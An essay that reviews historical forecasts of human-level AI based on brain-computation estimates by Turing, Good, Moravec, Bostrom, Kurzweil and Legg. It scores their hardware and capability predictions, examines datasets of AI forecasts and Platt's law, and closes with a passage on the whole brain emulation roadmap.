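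The systems that passed Turing's test needed far more storage than the 10^9 bits he expected. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 6.5 × 10^12 bits at 16 bits each. That is 6,500 times his estimate, though within the range he gave for the whole brain. He was further off on speed. The model needs about 8 × 10^11 operations to produce one token, which would have taken years on a computer of Turing's day, at a few thousand operations per second. Someone may still write a much smaller program that passes, so these comparisons do not prove that 10^9 bits is too few.

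The date also depended on the difficulty of the test. In a 1952 BBC discussion, Turing said it would be at least 100 years before a machine had a chance of passing with no questions barred.

### Good's price per neuron

The statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, based his forecasts more directly on neurons. In 1962 he guessed that a thinking machine would arrive in 1978 and derived its cost from a count of 10^10 neurons. Three years later, Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* described a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he expected such a machine to design still better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion".

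Good suggested that simulating every neuron in a brain might cost $100 billion, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He doubted that anyone would provide the money. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and thought sponsors were unlikely to offer more than about a thousandth of that, or £100 million (about $280 million at the time). To fit that budget, the price of an artificial neuron would have had to fall to about three cents.

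He gave no date for such a fall in price, but he wrote that large computers would "surely" reach a billion pulses per second by about 1980. The Cray-1, a leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, ran at 80 million. Manufacturers first sold processors that ran at a billion pulses per second in 2000.

Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotations, but none was. One failure at slightly better than even odds is only weak evidence of poor judgement, since a well-calibrated forecaster would often be wrong at those odds. His earlier guess of 1978 was also wrong, by a wider margin.

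His ideas about design have lasted better. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a huge artificial neural network, to do many things at once, and to learn from experience by positive and negative reinforcement. He also saw a weakness in using neuron counts as a threshold. Neurons are unreliable, so the brain presumably relies on much redundancy, and a machine made of reliable parts might need far fewer operations.

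### Moravec's first estimates

The roboticist Hans Moravec revised his forecast over about thirty years. In the early 1970s he compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits, and estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^12 operations per second. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* sets out a version of the calculation. Moravec assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch between firing and not firing a thousand times a second, which gives 4 × 10^13 bits per second. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, processed about 10^7 bits per second, and he called the ratio roughly a million. A PDP-10 carried out about a million instructions per second, so a million of them would carry out 10^12.

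He checked this ratio against his work on robot vision. By his estimate, the human visual system applies 10,000 simple operations to a million-point image every second, while a PDP-10 took at least 160 seconds to apply one such operation. The computer was therefore about 1.6 million times too slow. He reduced this to 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of the image. The visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain, so he again estimated that the whole brain was equivalent to about a million PDP-10s.

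Moravec planned to close this gap partly by buying more computers. In the late 1970s, about $1,000 bought a small machine somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, so $1 million bought a thousand of them. He expected prices to fall a hundredfold in five years and another tenfold in the next five. By about 1988, $1 million would buy the equivalent of a million such machines, "putting human equivalence within reach".

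Prices fell more slowly than that. Moravec later wrote that computers doubled in capacity every 18 months in the 1980s, or about a hundredfold in ten years rather than a thousandfold. He also wrote in his 2004 recollections that Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that cost about $6 million and ran at more than 10^13 operations per second. At that price, $1 million bought about 1.7 × 10^12 operations per second. The hardware target for 1988 was therefore met about fifteen years late, and machines had still not reached human equivalence.

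Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, used the same brain estimate but allowed more time, expecting a $10 million computer powerful enough for human equivalence by the start of the twenty-first century. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) mentions a $94 million computer that would run at 3 × 10^12 operations per second, or about $31 million for each 10^12. Computing power was doubling every 12 to 18 months, so the price of 10^12 operations per second should have fallen to $10 million in about 2000, as Moravec expected.

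In the same essay, Moravec also forecast "truly smart machines by 2010", a date he based on the pace of evolution and technology rather than on the neuron count. He noted that evolution had taken about 300 million years for each of the steps from the first neurons to worms, from worms to simple vertebrates, and from simple vertebrates to people. Technology seemed to take about 30 years for each comparable step. Electronic switching had developed by 1920 and computers by 1950, and he expected semi-intelligent machines by 1980. Another 30-year step gave 2010.

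### The retina sum

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated the brain's computing power differently. The retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement before sending signals to the brain. Robot vision programs do a similar job, so he used them to estimate how fast a computer must run to match the retina, then scaled the result up to the whole brain.

His 1998 paper gives the sum in full. The retina makes about a million detections at a time and repeats them ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so:

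retina: 1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so:

brain: 10^9 × 100,000 = 10^14 instructions per second

Moravec's years of writing such programs support the first step. The second is more doubtful. It assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computing for its size as the retina does, and the result depends on how size is measured. Moravec recalled that in 1988 he had scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10^13. Yet the 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, which would give 10^12. *Rise of the Robots*, an article Moravec wrote in 1999, compares weights instead. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuitry, which gives 7.5 × 10^13, and he rounded this to 10^14. The same estimate for the retina can therefore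 produce figures for the brain that differ a hundredfold.

The total also assumes very efficient software. 10^14 instructions per second is only 1,000 per second for each of 100 billion neurons, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He assumed programs would instead reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

Moravec tested the estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second to match that speed. That is a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of about one thirtieth, so Deep Blue's near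 equality with him seemed to support the retina-based estimate.

This test would have been hard to fail, because nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess. If the estimate had been 10^15, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would have sounded almost as plausible. The computing needed for championship chess also depends on the program. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described tests of old and new chess software. The tests indicated that modern algorithms could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth as much computing as the winner used.

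### Later hardware dates and a robot forecast

Moravec's later hardware dates were much more accurate than his first. *Mind Children* forecast that if progress continued at the same rate, a supercomputer costing $10 million would reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010, and a personal computer costing $1,000 would match it by 2030. Virginia Tech's $6 million machine met the first target by 2004. Microsoft's Xbox Series X, a $499 games console released in 2020, met the second target ten years early, with about 1.2 × 10^13 floating-point operations per second. Most of that speed comes from a graphics processor, which is less flexible than the general-purpose computer Moravec had in mind but well suited to neural networks.

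In 1998 he raised the requirement to 10^14 operations per second and expected the largest supercomputers to exceed it within a decade. IBM's Blue Gene/L did so in 2005. He also expected this power in home computers before 2030, and thought humanlike machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a $1,999 graphics card released in 2025, reaches about 10^14 operations per second in standard 32-bit arithmetic. Some cards under $1,000 pass that figure in the less precise 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. Expensive home computers therefore already have the power he forecast, and the deadline for reaching it at $1,000 is 2030.

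One of his capability forecasts can also be checked. *Rise of the Robots* predicted that by 2010 there would be robots as big as people with the abilities of a lizard, able to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. Moravec thought that 5,000 MIPS, or million instructions per second, would be enough to control them. Manufacturers were selling small robot vacuum cleaners by 2002, but by 2010 they were still not selling robots that could do all of these chores. Computing speed was not the obstacle, since the fastest desktop processors of 2010 ran at more than 100,000 MIPS, which on his scale was enough for a mouse. Computers passed a threshold based on animal brains, but robots did not gain the predicted abilities on time. A household robot also needs good sensors, hands and batteries, so this result is less relevant to forecasts of purely intellectual work.

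### Why Moravec's date moved

Moravec openly described his revisions in the preface to his book *Robot*, posted online as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*. He recalled that in 1978 he had thought a crash programme might achieve humanlike performance in ten years. He raised the estimate to twenty years in updated versions of the essay and to forty in *Mind Children* in 1988. In *Robot* he again estimated forty years, so the expected date had moved from 1988 to about 2028 and then to about 2038.

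Most of the first delay came from assuming a much smaller budget, though a critic could say that the date always stays out of reach. According to the preface, the magazine version of the 1978 essay called for investing billions of dollars in hardware for possibly one humanlike machine. The 1988 book assumed a personal computer costing $10,000. If the first budget was $1 billion, the second was 100,000 times smaller. Moravec (1991) wrote in *The Universal Robot* that machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century. At that rate, the price of the same computing power takes about 33 years to fall by a factor of 100,000. Raising the brain estimate from 10^12 to 10^13 adds another seven years. Together these changes account for the forty-year delay, although the starting budget is only approximate.

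Moravec focused on cheap machines because he tied progress in AI to the hardware that researchers had, so a powerful enough supercomputer somewhere else would not be sufficient. Between 1960 and 1990, ordinary computers became far more powerful, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS as research groups moved from shared mainframes to smaller computers of their own. He also thought it absurd to use a $20 million computer to imitate one person when there were "millions of inexpensive original-model humans." He did not foresee how much companies would later spend on computers for AI.

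### What Moravec predicted in 1988

People still disagree about which date *Mind Children* forecast. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a conversation in which Moravec announces that "strong AI" will arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky presents this as an early example of a method that never works. If he is right about the date, the book's main forecast failed, but if the date was 2028 or later, it is too early to tell.

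Several readers challenged this in comments on Yudkowsky's essay. Christiano said the 2010 date probably came from the book's passage about supercomputers, which dates the hardware but does not say AI will arrive at the same time. He thought the surrounding text suggested AI would transform society between 2010 and 2030, with wide uncertainty. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, pointed to a section titled "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028. After skimming the book, he concluded that this date was for humanlike computing power in a personal computer, and that Moravec seemed to expect machines to surpass people in every important way within 50 years, by about 2038.

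Another commenter, the pseudonymous writer gwern, reads the 1998 paper as saying only that cheap computers with the power of a brain will arrive in the 2020s, and that the research needed to use them can then begin. That is a fair summary of the hardware forecast, but Moravec also compares human abilities to a landscape that computers are slowly flooding, and expects even the highest peaks to be under water within another half century, or by about 2048.

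Lukas Finnveden, who also studies AI forecasting, pointed out how much error Moravec allowed for. According to *Mind Children*, a thousandfold error in the brain estimate would shift the date by about 20 years. In Yudkowsky's conversation, the imaginary Moravec says that two tenfold errors in the same direction would shift it by only about seven years. At the book's rate they would shift it by about thirteen, so the real forecast was less precise than the version Yudkowsky criticises.

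Yudkowsky replied that Moravec may have changed the argument between 1988 and 1998, after watching ten more years pass. *The Universal Robot*, an article from 1991, makes this unlikely. It repeated the estimate of 10^13 operations per second from *Mind Children* (1988) and expected robots that reason like people between 2030 and 2040. The preface to *Robot* also describes the 1988 forecast as humanlike performance "in forty years".

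In 2004 Moravec remembered forecasting in the book that a $10,000 computer would reach 10^13 operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. The preface mentions the same price, but the passage that Christiano quotes gives $1,000 by 2030. At the rate Moravec used, a tenfold difference in price corresponds to about seven years, too few to support a date of 2010. His 2004 account also leaves out the $10 million supercomputer, which seems to be the source of the 2010 date.

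The 1988 forecast is therefore best read as predicting human-level machines between about 2028 and 2040. Moravec's prediction of "truly smart machines by 2010" comes from the 1978 essay and rests on the evolutionary analogy. Yudkowsky's broader objection, that nobody knows how much computing human-level AI requires, does not depend on Moravec's date. Yudkowsky credits Moravec for the supercomputer forecast and says the 10^13 mark was reached in 2008, but Moravec had reported in 2004 that several supercomputers had already passed it.

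### Bostrom's range

In a 1998 paper, Bostrom gave two estimates of the brain's computing power. For the higher one, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he gave as 10^17 operations per second. His signalling rate is at least a hundred times Carlsmith's, which helps explain why his total is also far higher. For the lower estimate, he used Moravec's figure of 10^14.

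The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. To reach 10^14, speed had to double about six times. Bostrom allowed 12 to 18 months for each doubling and got a date between 2004 and 2008. Blue Gene/L reached that speed in 2005. For his higher estimate, 10^17, he gave 2015 to 2024. The American supercomputer Summit passed 10^17 in 2018, and Fugaku passed the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10^17 in 2020, so the forecast succeeds with either figure. These hardware dates were more reliable than Bostrom expected, since he had warned that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, was not much use for predictions beyond about 2012.

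He argued that superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century, or by about 2033. He expected researchers to develop the software by copying the brain's methods of learning, and did not assume it would appear automatically once the hardware existed. He thought neuroscience might reveal enough about the cortex by 2004 to 2008 to allow an efficient simulation.

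Bostrom wrote that backpropagation, a method of training neural networks by tracing errors back through their connections, worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well. He thought that a method closer to the brain's own might do better. Developers now use backpropagation to train networks with hundreds of billions of parameters, without first working out how the cortex learns. If superhuman AI arrives by 2033, Bostrom will have been right about the date but wrong about an important part of how it would be developed.

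### Kurzweil and Legg

In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, assuming 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second at each connection. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing in about 2023.

Hardware fell short of Kurzweil's forecast. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a leading graphics card of the time, cost $1,599 at its launch in late 2022 and ran at about 8 × 10^13 operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic. That is about 5 × 10^13 for $1,000, or 400 times less than Kurzweil's figure. With 8-bit arithmetic, which many AI programs can use, the shortfall is still about fiftyfold. If computing power for a given price doubles every two years, a fiftyfold gap takes about eleven years to close and a 400-fold gap about seventeen.

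Moravec's hardware dates were more successful partly because he assumed that less computing power was needed. In 1998 his requirement for a $1,000 computer was 1/200 of Kurzweil's, and he allowed a few more years to reach it. This does not show that Moravec was right about the brain, because a lower estimate always gives an easier hardware target, whether or not it is enough for human-level AI.

Kurzweil has kept to 2029 as his date for human-level AI. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by then. The bet requires two-hour interviews, which are much more demanding than the five-minute conversations in Turing's forecast, so GPT-4.5's success in Jones and Bergen's study does not settle it.

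Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, has said that he first arrived at a date of about 2028 after reading Kurzweil, in around 2001. He was persuaded that computing power and available data would grow exponentially for decades. By 2011 he had published the forecast on his blog as a probability distribution with a mean of 2028. Legg's forecast is less closely tied to the brain than the others because it does not rely on a particular count of neurons or synapses.

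On 25 November 2026, Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, the news site Digg reported that month in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. By minimal AGI he means a system that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do, a lower standard than matching the best experts. Unlike Moravec's, his date has hardly moved in about 25 years, but his recent estimate is another forecast by the same person, so it is not evidence that the first one was correct.

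Several of these forecasts cluster between about 2028 and 2040, but they are not independent. Bostrom used Moravec's figure for the brain, and Legg took much of his reasoning from Kurzweil. All of these forecasts also relied on the same long trend in the price of computing. If they prove roughly right, they should count for much less than five separate successes.

### The scores

In the table, "met" means the event happened by the forecast date, and "late" means it happened afterwards. "Missed" means the date passed and the event has still not clearly happened. "Open" means the date has not yet arrived. Brain estimates are in operations per second unless the table gives another unit.

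| Forecast | Brain estimate | Hardware | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | 10^10 to 10^15 bits of storage, with 10^9 enough for the game | 10^9 bits by about 2000: **met** by 1990 | Five-minute imitation game by about 2000: **late**, 2025 |
| Good, 1962 | 10^10 neurons | No date | Thinking machine in 1978: **missed** |
| Good, 1965 | About 5 × 10^9 neurons in the cortex | A billion pulses per second by about 1980: **late**, 2000 | Ultraintelligent machine by 2000, at better than even odds: **missed** |
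| Moravec, 1978, ten-year plan | 10^12, below Carlsmith's range | $1 million machine by about 1988: **late**, by 2004 | Human equivalence perhaps in the 1980s: **missed** |
| Moravec, 1978, evolutionary analogy | 10^12, below Carlsmith's range | $10 million machine by about 2000: **met**, approximately | "Truly smart machines" by 2010: **late** at best, depending on the definition |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13, within the range | $10 million machine before 2010: **met** by 2004. $1,000 machine by 2030: **met** in 2020 | Human-level machines in about 2028 to 2040: **open** |
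| Moravec, 1998 and 1999 | 10^14, within the range | Supercomputer by about 2008: **met** in 2005. $1,000 machine by about 2030: **open** | Lizard-level household robots by 2010: **missed**. Human-level robots by 2040: **open** |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 to 10^17, partly above the range | 10^14 in 2004 to 2008: **met** in 2005. 10^17 in 2015 to 2024: **met** in 2018 | Superintelligence by about 2033: **open** |
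| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16, above the range | $1,000 machine in about 2023: **missed** | Human-level AI in 2029: **open** |
| Legg, about 2001 | None of his own | No specific date | Human-level AI in about 2028: **open** |

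## What large collections of AI forecasts show

People tend to remember forecasts that were strikingly right or wrong, so a few famous forecasters may give a misleading picture. A fairer test would compare brain-based forecasts with all the others that researchers can find. Several researchers have collected forecasts, but none has published that comparison. Their collections do show that forecasts of all kinds have varied widely, and that people have usually expected human-level AI within a few decades of when they were writing.

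### The 95 dated predictions

Most of the evidence comes from one collection, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled from a literature search for the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It contains 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, analysed the 95 that gave or implied a date for human-level AI. They classed 62 as expert predictions, from people in AI, software and related fields, and 33 as non-expert, mostly from journalists and other writers.

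Few of the predictions stated both a year and a probability, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single date. He took the midpoint of a range, the median answer in a survey, or the year to which someone gave a 50% chance. If a prediction covered only superintelligence or some partial form of AI, he used its date unchanged. One entry was his own 2007 guess that AI would arrive in 2207. In *AI timeline prediction data*, he wrote that he had counted this guess as non-expert and no longer stood by it.

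The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Among the experts, 21 of 62 (34%) predicted that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of the 33 non-experts (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise brought no visible benefit, and that recent predictions probably suffered from the same biases as the failed ones.

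The sample is too small to show that experts and non-experts forecast equally well. With 62 people in one group and 33 in the other, the comparison could easily miss a real difference of ten or even twenty percentage points. A reader raised this problem in the comments on *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong's blog post about the same data. Armstrong agreed and said that a formal statistical test would have given a false sense of certainty.

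In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) studied five cases closely instead of surveying a large collection, including the plan for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, and Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Five cases chosen for their fame can't provide a success rate, but they concluded that experts tend to be overconfident and that explicit models do better than expert judgement. The second conclusion slightly favours brain-based forecasts, because they at least set out their assumptions and arithmetic.

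### A smaller set of 65

The research group AI Impacts later cleaned up the collection. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, it removed duplicates, survey summaries, entries that were not about general AI, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. It also added some predictions that the first search had missed, bringing the total to 65.

Armstrong and AI Impacts also coded the dates differently. Under Armstrong's rules, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could become dates 50 years apart, although the speakers probably meant much the same thing. AI Impacts instead recorded the earliest year by which a statement implied that AI was more likely than not, and the latest year by which it implied that AI was less likely than not. The median was 2037 for the first measure and 2033 for the second.

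Predictions made before and after 2000 looked ahead by similar numbers of years. The exceptions were six predictions from before 1980, which all looked ahead less than the overall median of 30 years. The probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 64, so the first generation of forecasters was probably unusually optimistic.

Forecast dates also seem to depend on who makes the forecast. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and 2051 for other AI researchers. People who already expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it. People who volunteered a prediction in public also gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* suggests that experts' dates may be biased by decades because optimists are over-represented.

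Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed the history of AI forecasting for Open Philanthropy and tracked down many of the original sources. He found that the 65 predictions came from a narrow range of people. The earliest AI scientists made five of them, and a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s made 18. Another 23 came from interviews that one person, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012. These three sources account for about 70% of the predictions. The three studies share most of their data, and Muehlhauser had helped to commission the original search, so their agreement adds little evidence.

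### Platt's law

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky cites "Platt's law", a half-joking rule that any AI forecast puts strong AI thirty years after the forecast is made. Cotra's 2020 report, with a median of about 2050, fits the rule almost exactly. Yudkowsky suspects that thirty years sounds reasonable to people, and that a model with enough adjustable assumptions will produce that figure.

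The writer Charles Platt seems to have said something different. Yudkowsky's source is a 1993 essay by the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge, reproduced online as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and noted Platt's point that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the previous thirty years. Platt's remark was about how long people had been making such claims, not how far ahead they looked. To avoid the problem, Vinge gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

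Yudkowsky's version is easy to write down. If someone makes a forecast in year t and predicts AI in year T, then:

T − t = 30

The points on a graph of predicted dates against the dates the forecasts were made should lie along a line that rises by one year every year. If all forecasters predicted the same date, the line would be flat.

Matthew Barnett, who studies AI forecasting, drew Platt's line on AI Impacts' graph and thought it fitted well enough for a half-joking rule. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, thought the data were barely adequate even from 1994 on, and put the median gap for that period at about 35 years. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that a proper trend line would not be close to Platt's.

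Barnett then fitted a line using ordinary least squares, which a few extreme points can shift a lot. The line matched Platt's law poorly, and implied that a forecast made in 2020 should put AI more than 30 years away. When he dropped every prediction later than 2100, the fit became passable and the median forecast was 25 years ahead. He admitted that this cut-off was arbitrary. Removing the longest forecasts was also bound to shorten the median.

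AI Impacts' statistics support only a weak form of the law. The correlation between the year a prediction was made and the gap to its predicted date was 0.13, so the year explains less than 2% of the variation in the gap. The typical gap changed little over time, but individual gaps varied too widely for the law to hold for "any" forecast. *Biological Anchors* adds that a typical gap of about thirty years is not damning in itself, because every collection has some typical gap.

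### What a constant gap would prove

A constant gap between the year a forecast is made and the year it predicts should worry brain-based forecasters more than others, because their formula gives a fixed date once they have chosen a threshold, a budget and a growth rate for computing power. The gap should then shrink by one year every year. To keep finding a gap of thirty years, a forecaster would have to keep raising the threshold, cutting the budget or lowering the growth rate. Moravec did cut his assumed budget between 1978 and 1988, for stated reasons. If a forecaster's changes always offset the time that had passed, readers could reasonably suspect that the forecaster had picked the date first and chosen the assumptions to fit it.

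The collections cannot show that this happened, because most of the people in them appear only once or twice. Different people's forecasts could all fall the same number of years after they were made even if each person reasoned honestly from a different starting point.

A forecaster who thinks AI depends on an unpredictable discovery should keep predicting that AI is the same number of years away. If the discovery has a 2.3% chance of happening each year, the median wait is thirty years, and it stays at thirty years until the discovery is made.

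A constant gap between the date of a forecast and the predicted arrival of AI also does not show that the latest forecast is wrong. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, a forecast of "thirty years" was thirty years too early in 1970 but correct in 2000. Karnofsky similarly argues that "a few decades" has been a good answer for the last few decades on his own view of when AI will arrive, and even more so on Yudkowsky's. He also disputes that Cotra's model automatically gives thirty years. His own median was forty years, and he knew several people who had used the same report to reach medians of fifteen years or less.

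### The missing comparison

Armstrong and Sotala group brain-based forecasts into a type they call "Moore's law hence AI". They object that these forecasts treat AI as the product of steady work, like the yearly improvement of computer chips. People are fairly good at predicting how long steady work will take, but not when someone will have a new idea. A brain-based forecaster therefore needs to show that AI requires no new ideas, but Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often skipped this step.

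They gave no separate results for brain-based forecasts, however. They sorted forecasting methods into six groups, such as causal models, philosophical arguments and expert authority, none of which is specific to forecasts that use brain counts. AI Impacts grouped people by field, and Muehlhauser grouped them by period and social circle. To compare brain-based forecasts with others, someone would have to reread the sources, mark which dates came from brain estimates, and match them with other forecasts from the same years.

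Muehlhauser reports that the original search found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated computing power until it reached an estimate of the brain's. Most researchers had stopped naming dates after the disappointments of the 1960s, so the collection has no other forecasts from those two decades to compare with these brain-based ones.

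Without such a comparison, people have relied on their impressions. Christiano, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, wrote that forecasts resembling Cotra's had "fared relatively well compared to the alternatives". He argued that anyone who says a method never works should name one that worked better. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the essay appeared, replied that criticism can be useful even if the critic has no complete alternative. Christiano accepted that, but still thought that without evidence from the record, "never works" was an overstatement.

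Christiano's own evidence was also thin, as he acknowledged when he said he could easily change his mind. He cited no dataset, and the one forecast he discussed in detail was Moravec's from 1988, whose main date has not yet passed. Good's guess of 1978 and Moravec's ten-year plan also used brain estimates, and both were wrong. They did no better than the 1967 forecast by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

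Karnofsky also praised Moravec's forecast, although he took its date to be 2010 to 2020 and himself expected transformative AI in about 2060, at least forty years later. The forecast impressed him because he was comparing it with the common assumption that AI was too remote to think about. That is a low standard, and meeting it does not show that brain estimates work better than other ways of choosing a date.

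### How dates have moved since 2020

Recent medians have mostly moved earlier. AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed machine-learning researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that outperforms people at all tasks. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* reports that their median date was 2059 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The time between the survey and the median date therefore fell from 37 years to 24. Under Platt's law, it would have stayed at 37 years, and the median date would have moved to 2060.

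The wording of the question made a bigger difference than this change. Other participants in the 2023 survey were asked about "full automation of labor", meaning AI that outperforms people in all occupations, and their median was 2116. The two events sound almost the same, but the medians were 69 years apart. In the 2016 survey, the median for full automation was 2138, according to a post by Barnett quoted in Cold Takes' *Replies to Ancient Tweets*.

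By August 2022, Cotra had also moved her median forecast from 2050 to 2040, according to the title of a post linked from *Draft report on AI timelines*.

In 2022, *Biological Anchors* counted it in Cotra's favour that surveyed experts and users of the forecasting site Metaculus had reached similar dates to hers, but raised the possibility that they all shared the same bias. In February 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on the same blog, Astral Codex Ten, described a date in the 2050s as no longer plausible and put the current range of opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s. These revisions moved the expected dates earlier, whereas the forecasts of the 1960s and 1970s failed because AI took longer than people expected.

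### What the collections leave out

Collections of AI forecasts contain fewer independent forecasts than entries because some people appear more than once. When Sotala counted each person only once in an analysis of forecasters' lifespans, about 65 predictions fell to 46. Good made at least four forecasts. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which gives 1972 to 1989. He later gave dates of 1978 and "within the twentieth century", and in 1970 he settled on about 1994, give or take ten years. Counting these as four separate failures would exaggerate the evidence against his method.

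Collections of dated forecasts can also easily miss cautious people, who often gave no date. In 1963 Shannon compared the brain's neurons, which he put at ten billion, with the few thousand in the largest simulated networks. He added that nobody would know how to connect ten billion components even if they had them. He concluded that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". His forecast used a brain count as a reason for caution, but it had no date, so these collections would leave it out.

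Some of the best-known failed forecasts are also less clear-cut than they look. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky said the quotation was made up, and Muehlhauser found other serious errors in the article. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". But he also expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, so he may not have meant human-level AI.

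In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% said computers would take more than 50 years to reach adult human intelligence, which meant after 2022. They were right that it would take at least that long, but people rarely quote them.

The collections also can't show whether forecasters generally predict human-level AI too early or too late. Only 15 of Armstrong and Sotala's 95 dates had passed by 2012, and more than half of the dates in AI Impacts' version are still in the future. Until human-level AI arrives, a forecast can be proved too early but not too late, so all the known errors are forecasts that were too early, and this would be true even if forecasters had no bias. If human-level AI arrives in the 2030s, predictions of 2060 will have been too late.

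Short-range forecasts can be checked sooner. The 2016 survey asked researchers when AI would reach 32 specific milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events six years later and judged that the researchers had the overall pace about right, though it was often hard to say exactly when AI had reached a milestone. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. Benchmark results can therefore provide some evidence about whether earlier or later dates are right, but someone who thinks the tests measure the wrong things can expect rapid gains and still give a late date for human-level AI.

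## Attempts to simulate whole brains

Some forecasts of human-level AI assume that enough simulated neurons and synapses would make a working mind. The forecasts can take decades to check, but researchers can already test this assumption by building a network the size of a brain and running it. Several groups have built very large networks, including one with as many neurons as a human brain, but none has shown anything like the abilities of the animal it represents. Models of much smaller brains have reproduced more behaviour because researchers have better measurements of those brains.

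### The 2008 roadmap

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) described what would be needed to copy a human brain in software. They distinguished a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward behaviour, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal processes that cause it. To make an emulation, engineers would scan a preserved brain, use the images to work out how each part behaves, and run the resulting model. They would need to know how the parts work, but not how those parts together produce intelligence.

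The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends on how much detail the simulation must include. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail, from broad mental functions down to quantum physics. At the third level, for example, they assumed 10^13 connections between groups of neurons, each needing 100 operations per second, for a total of 10^15 operations per second. They calculated the earliest year in which $1 million would buy a fast enough computer. The first date in the table comes from extending the price trend for supercomputers, and the second from extending a slower trend for ordinary computers.

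| Level | What the model includes | FLOP/s | Earliest year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 to 2023 |
| 4 | Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^18 | 2019 to 2042 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents in each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 2033 to 2068 |
| 6 | Concentrations of chemicals in each part | 10^25 | 2044 to 2087 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10^43 | 2111 to 2201 |

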